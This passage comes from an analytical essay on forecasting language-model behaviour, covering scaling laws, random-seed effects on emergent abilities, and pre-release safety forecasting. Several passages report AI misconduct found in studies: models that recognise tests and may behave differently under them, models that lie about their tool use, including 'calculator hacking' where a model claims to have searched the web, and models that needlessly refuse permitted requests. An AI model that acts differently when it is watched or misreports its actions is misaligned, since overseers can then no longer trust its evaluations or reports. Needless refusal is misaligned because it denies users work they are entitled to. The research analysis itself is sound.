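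These results come from one pilot with simple two-choice tests. They suggest that behavior may follow formulas that differ by risk. Even the two clearer results did not follow a single power law closely, because the effort grew faster among the larger models. A curve fitted to the small models would have underestimated the effort needed for the large ones.

A formula still requires regularity and feedback, because researchers must fit it to past outcomes. But it can reduce how many outcomes they need, so feedback too sparse to train an expert's intuition may be enough. The Chinchilla formula has only five fitted values, whereas a chess master learns tens of thousands of patterns. Researchers can also use a formula to extrapolate from small training runs to sizes that nobody has tried.

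### Lessons that expire

When developers change their training methods, earlier outcomes can become a poor guide to later ones. In tests by Hu and colleagues, standard formulas did badly on some unfamiliar models, including OLMo-Hybrid, which replaces some attention layers with recurrent layers, an older way of processing text in sequence.

A new design can also make an old loss curve useless, but forecasters of loss can recover faster because they can train another set of small models and fit a new curve before the large run starts. Forecasters of behavior can repeat their tests just as quickly, but they may have to wait until after release to find out whether the tests predicted it correctly.

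The number of useful outcomes depends on how long the lessons from them stay true. If methods change every ten weeks, someone who sees 100 outcomes a week gets 1,000 before the change, while someone who sees one a month gets two. Changes in methods therefore make prediction harder partly by limiting useful feedback. They also reduce validity, because a relation that holds for only ten weeks is not stable over a career.

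Some behavior changes slowly even when methods change. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that models from the same family are more alike in what they refuse than models from different families, even across several generations. On one test, needless refusals rose only from 6.6% in a Llama 2 model to 8.6% in a Llama 3.1 model, and harmful answers stayed below 0.12%. This is probably because each developer keeps a similar approach to safety training. Someone who knows one family well might therefore predict the refusals of its next model fairly accurately, but do worse with a competitor's model.

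### Thresholds and random seeds

Some abilities appear suddenly, and which training runs acquire them depends partly on chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition with hundreds of different random seeds, then tested them on longer numbers than those in their training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The share that did well rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped. The split remained with a continuous measure of error, so a strict scoring rule can't explain it.

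Language models showed the same split. Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and retrained it with 80 different random seeds. When questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, made up 10% of the training text, some runs scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored about 25% or higher.

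Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that the point in training when a capability emerges is also random. They studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated sequence, but at different points in training, and some of the smaller models never learned to do it. The models that learned the task did so abruptly, when their attention mechanisms began to pick out the relevant earlier tokens. When the team copied those attention patterns into a version of a model saved just before the jump, that version could mostly do the task.

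Suppose that half of the runs at some size score 60% and the other half score 0%. A forecast of 30% matches the average but is 30 points off for every run. A forecaster who saw more runs would learn the odds, but still wouldn't know which score the next run would get. Forecasters usually see only one run at each size, so they could mistake a gradual change in the odds for a sharp threshold.

Seed variation therefore makes outcomes less regular, which limits prediction however good the feedback is. By contrast, forecasters can learn where a true threshold is once they have seen enough models on both sides of it. These experiments used small models, and the larger of these succeeded more reliably, so seed variation may matter little for a leading model's familiar skills. It could still matter for skills the model can only just learn.

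### Models that react to tests

A model may behave differently if it recognizes a test, whereas soil and grain don't change when a judge inspects them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to avoid this problem at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply.

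When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It seemed to recognize the traditional tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. Recognition thus weakens the second condition by making feedback less accurate. Developers can reduce recognition for ordinary conversations, but this will be harder for dangerous situations that seldom arise in real use.

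Developers also react to forecasts. A developer that expects a model to deceive users will probably try to fix the problem before release. The forecast may then look wrong even though it was useful. To judge the forecast fairly, researchers would need to record which version of the model it was about and test that version.

### Cases that break the usual order

Feedback density isn't the only thing that affects predictability. In several cases, dense feedback goes with poor prediction or sparse feedback with good prediction.

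| | Good prediction | Poor prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense feedback | Loss of small models; refusal of clearly harmful requests; rates of common misbehavior | Best model size for a given amount of compute, 2020–2022; calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 |
| Sparse feedback | Final loss of the largest Delphi model; rare harmful answers, to within about a factor of ten | Emergent misalignment before its discovery |

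Refusal is a disposition, but it is common and easy to count. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then made the same requests in new conversations. The models' predictions were right 80% to 95.7% of the time. On requests that a model refused only some of the time, accuracy fell to 56% to 79%.

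Most of this success may need little insight. Refusal is predictable largely because it depends on how harmful a request is, which anyone can see. Gondil sorted the requests into five levels of harm. The models refused only 0.3% of requests at the middle level, but 57% at the level above it. If the models answered everything at the two safest levels and refused everything at the most harmful one, someone who predicted refusal for just the top two levels would be right about 93% of the time.

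In a larger test with real users, Williams and colleagues used their replayed conversations to forecast how often new models would misbehave, including by producing forbidden content or lying about their use of tools. Over three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast had the correct direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

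However, assuming no change from the previous model worked about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were more accurate than the previous model's rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was no better. In the published figures, the correlation with the actual rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the previous rates. The forecasts did better mainly when behavior changed a lot. With loss, by contrast, assuming no change gives a large error, and a formula removes nearly all of it. The same model graded both the replayed and the real conversations, so their agreement doesn't show that its counts were correct.

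The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate, 11.0, would have been a much better guess. The team attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, so test results can be misleading for reasons other than the model recognizing the test.

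Feedback density explains why people can forecast the loss of small models and the rates of common misbehavior, and why they missed emergent misalignment. It doesn't explain the mistake about model size. Researchers had plenty of loss measurements, but not from the smaller, longer-trained models that would have revealed the mistake. Feedback explains both this mistake and the one about calculator hacking only if we consider its accuracy as well as its density.

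The forecast for Delphi's largest model succeeded without many outcomes at that size, which is evidence against any version of the account that requires them. Loss followed a regular pattern from small models to large ones, so a formula could make up for the sparse feedback. Jones and colleagues forecast rare harmful answers in a similar way, using a formula to extend a regular pattern from a small test to as many as a thousand times more prompts.

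An account that includes density, accuracy and regularity can explain almost any case afterward. If a forecast based on sparse feedback succeeds, the account's defenders can point to a regularity, and if one based on dense feedback fails, they can say the feedback was inaccurate. To avoid another circular argument, researchers would have to measure regularity and accuracy before they know how well the forecasts did. Marin had its curve before Delphi's largest run finished, but the explanation for Kaplan's mistake came years later.

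The strongest evidence against the account would be an outcome that experienced people predict badly despite little noise and plenty of accurate feedback. None of the poor predictions in the table is clearly such a case. The ArchitectureIQ quiz comes close because its questions have almost no noise, but the researchers who took it had little practice with such tiny networks. If they still did badly after answering a few thousand questions and promptly seeing the correct answer to each, lack of feedback would no longer be a good explanation.
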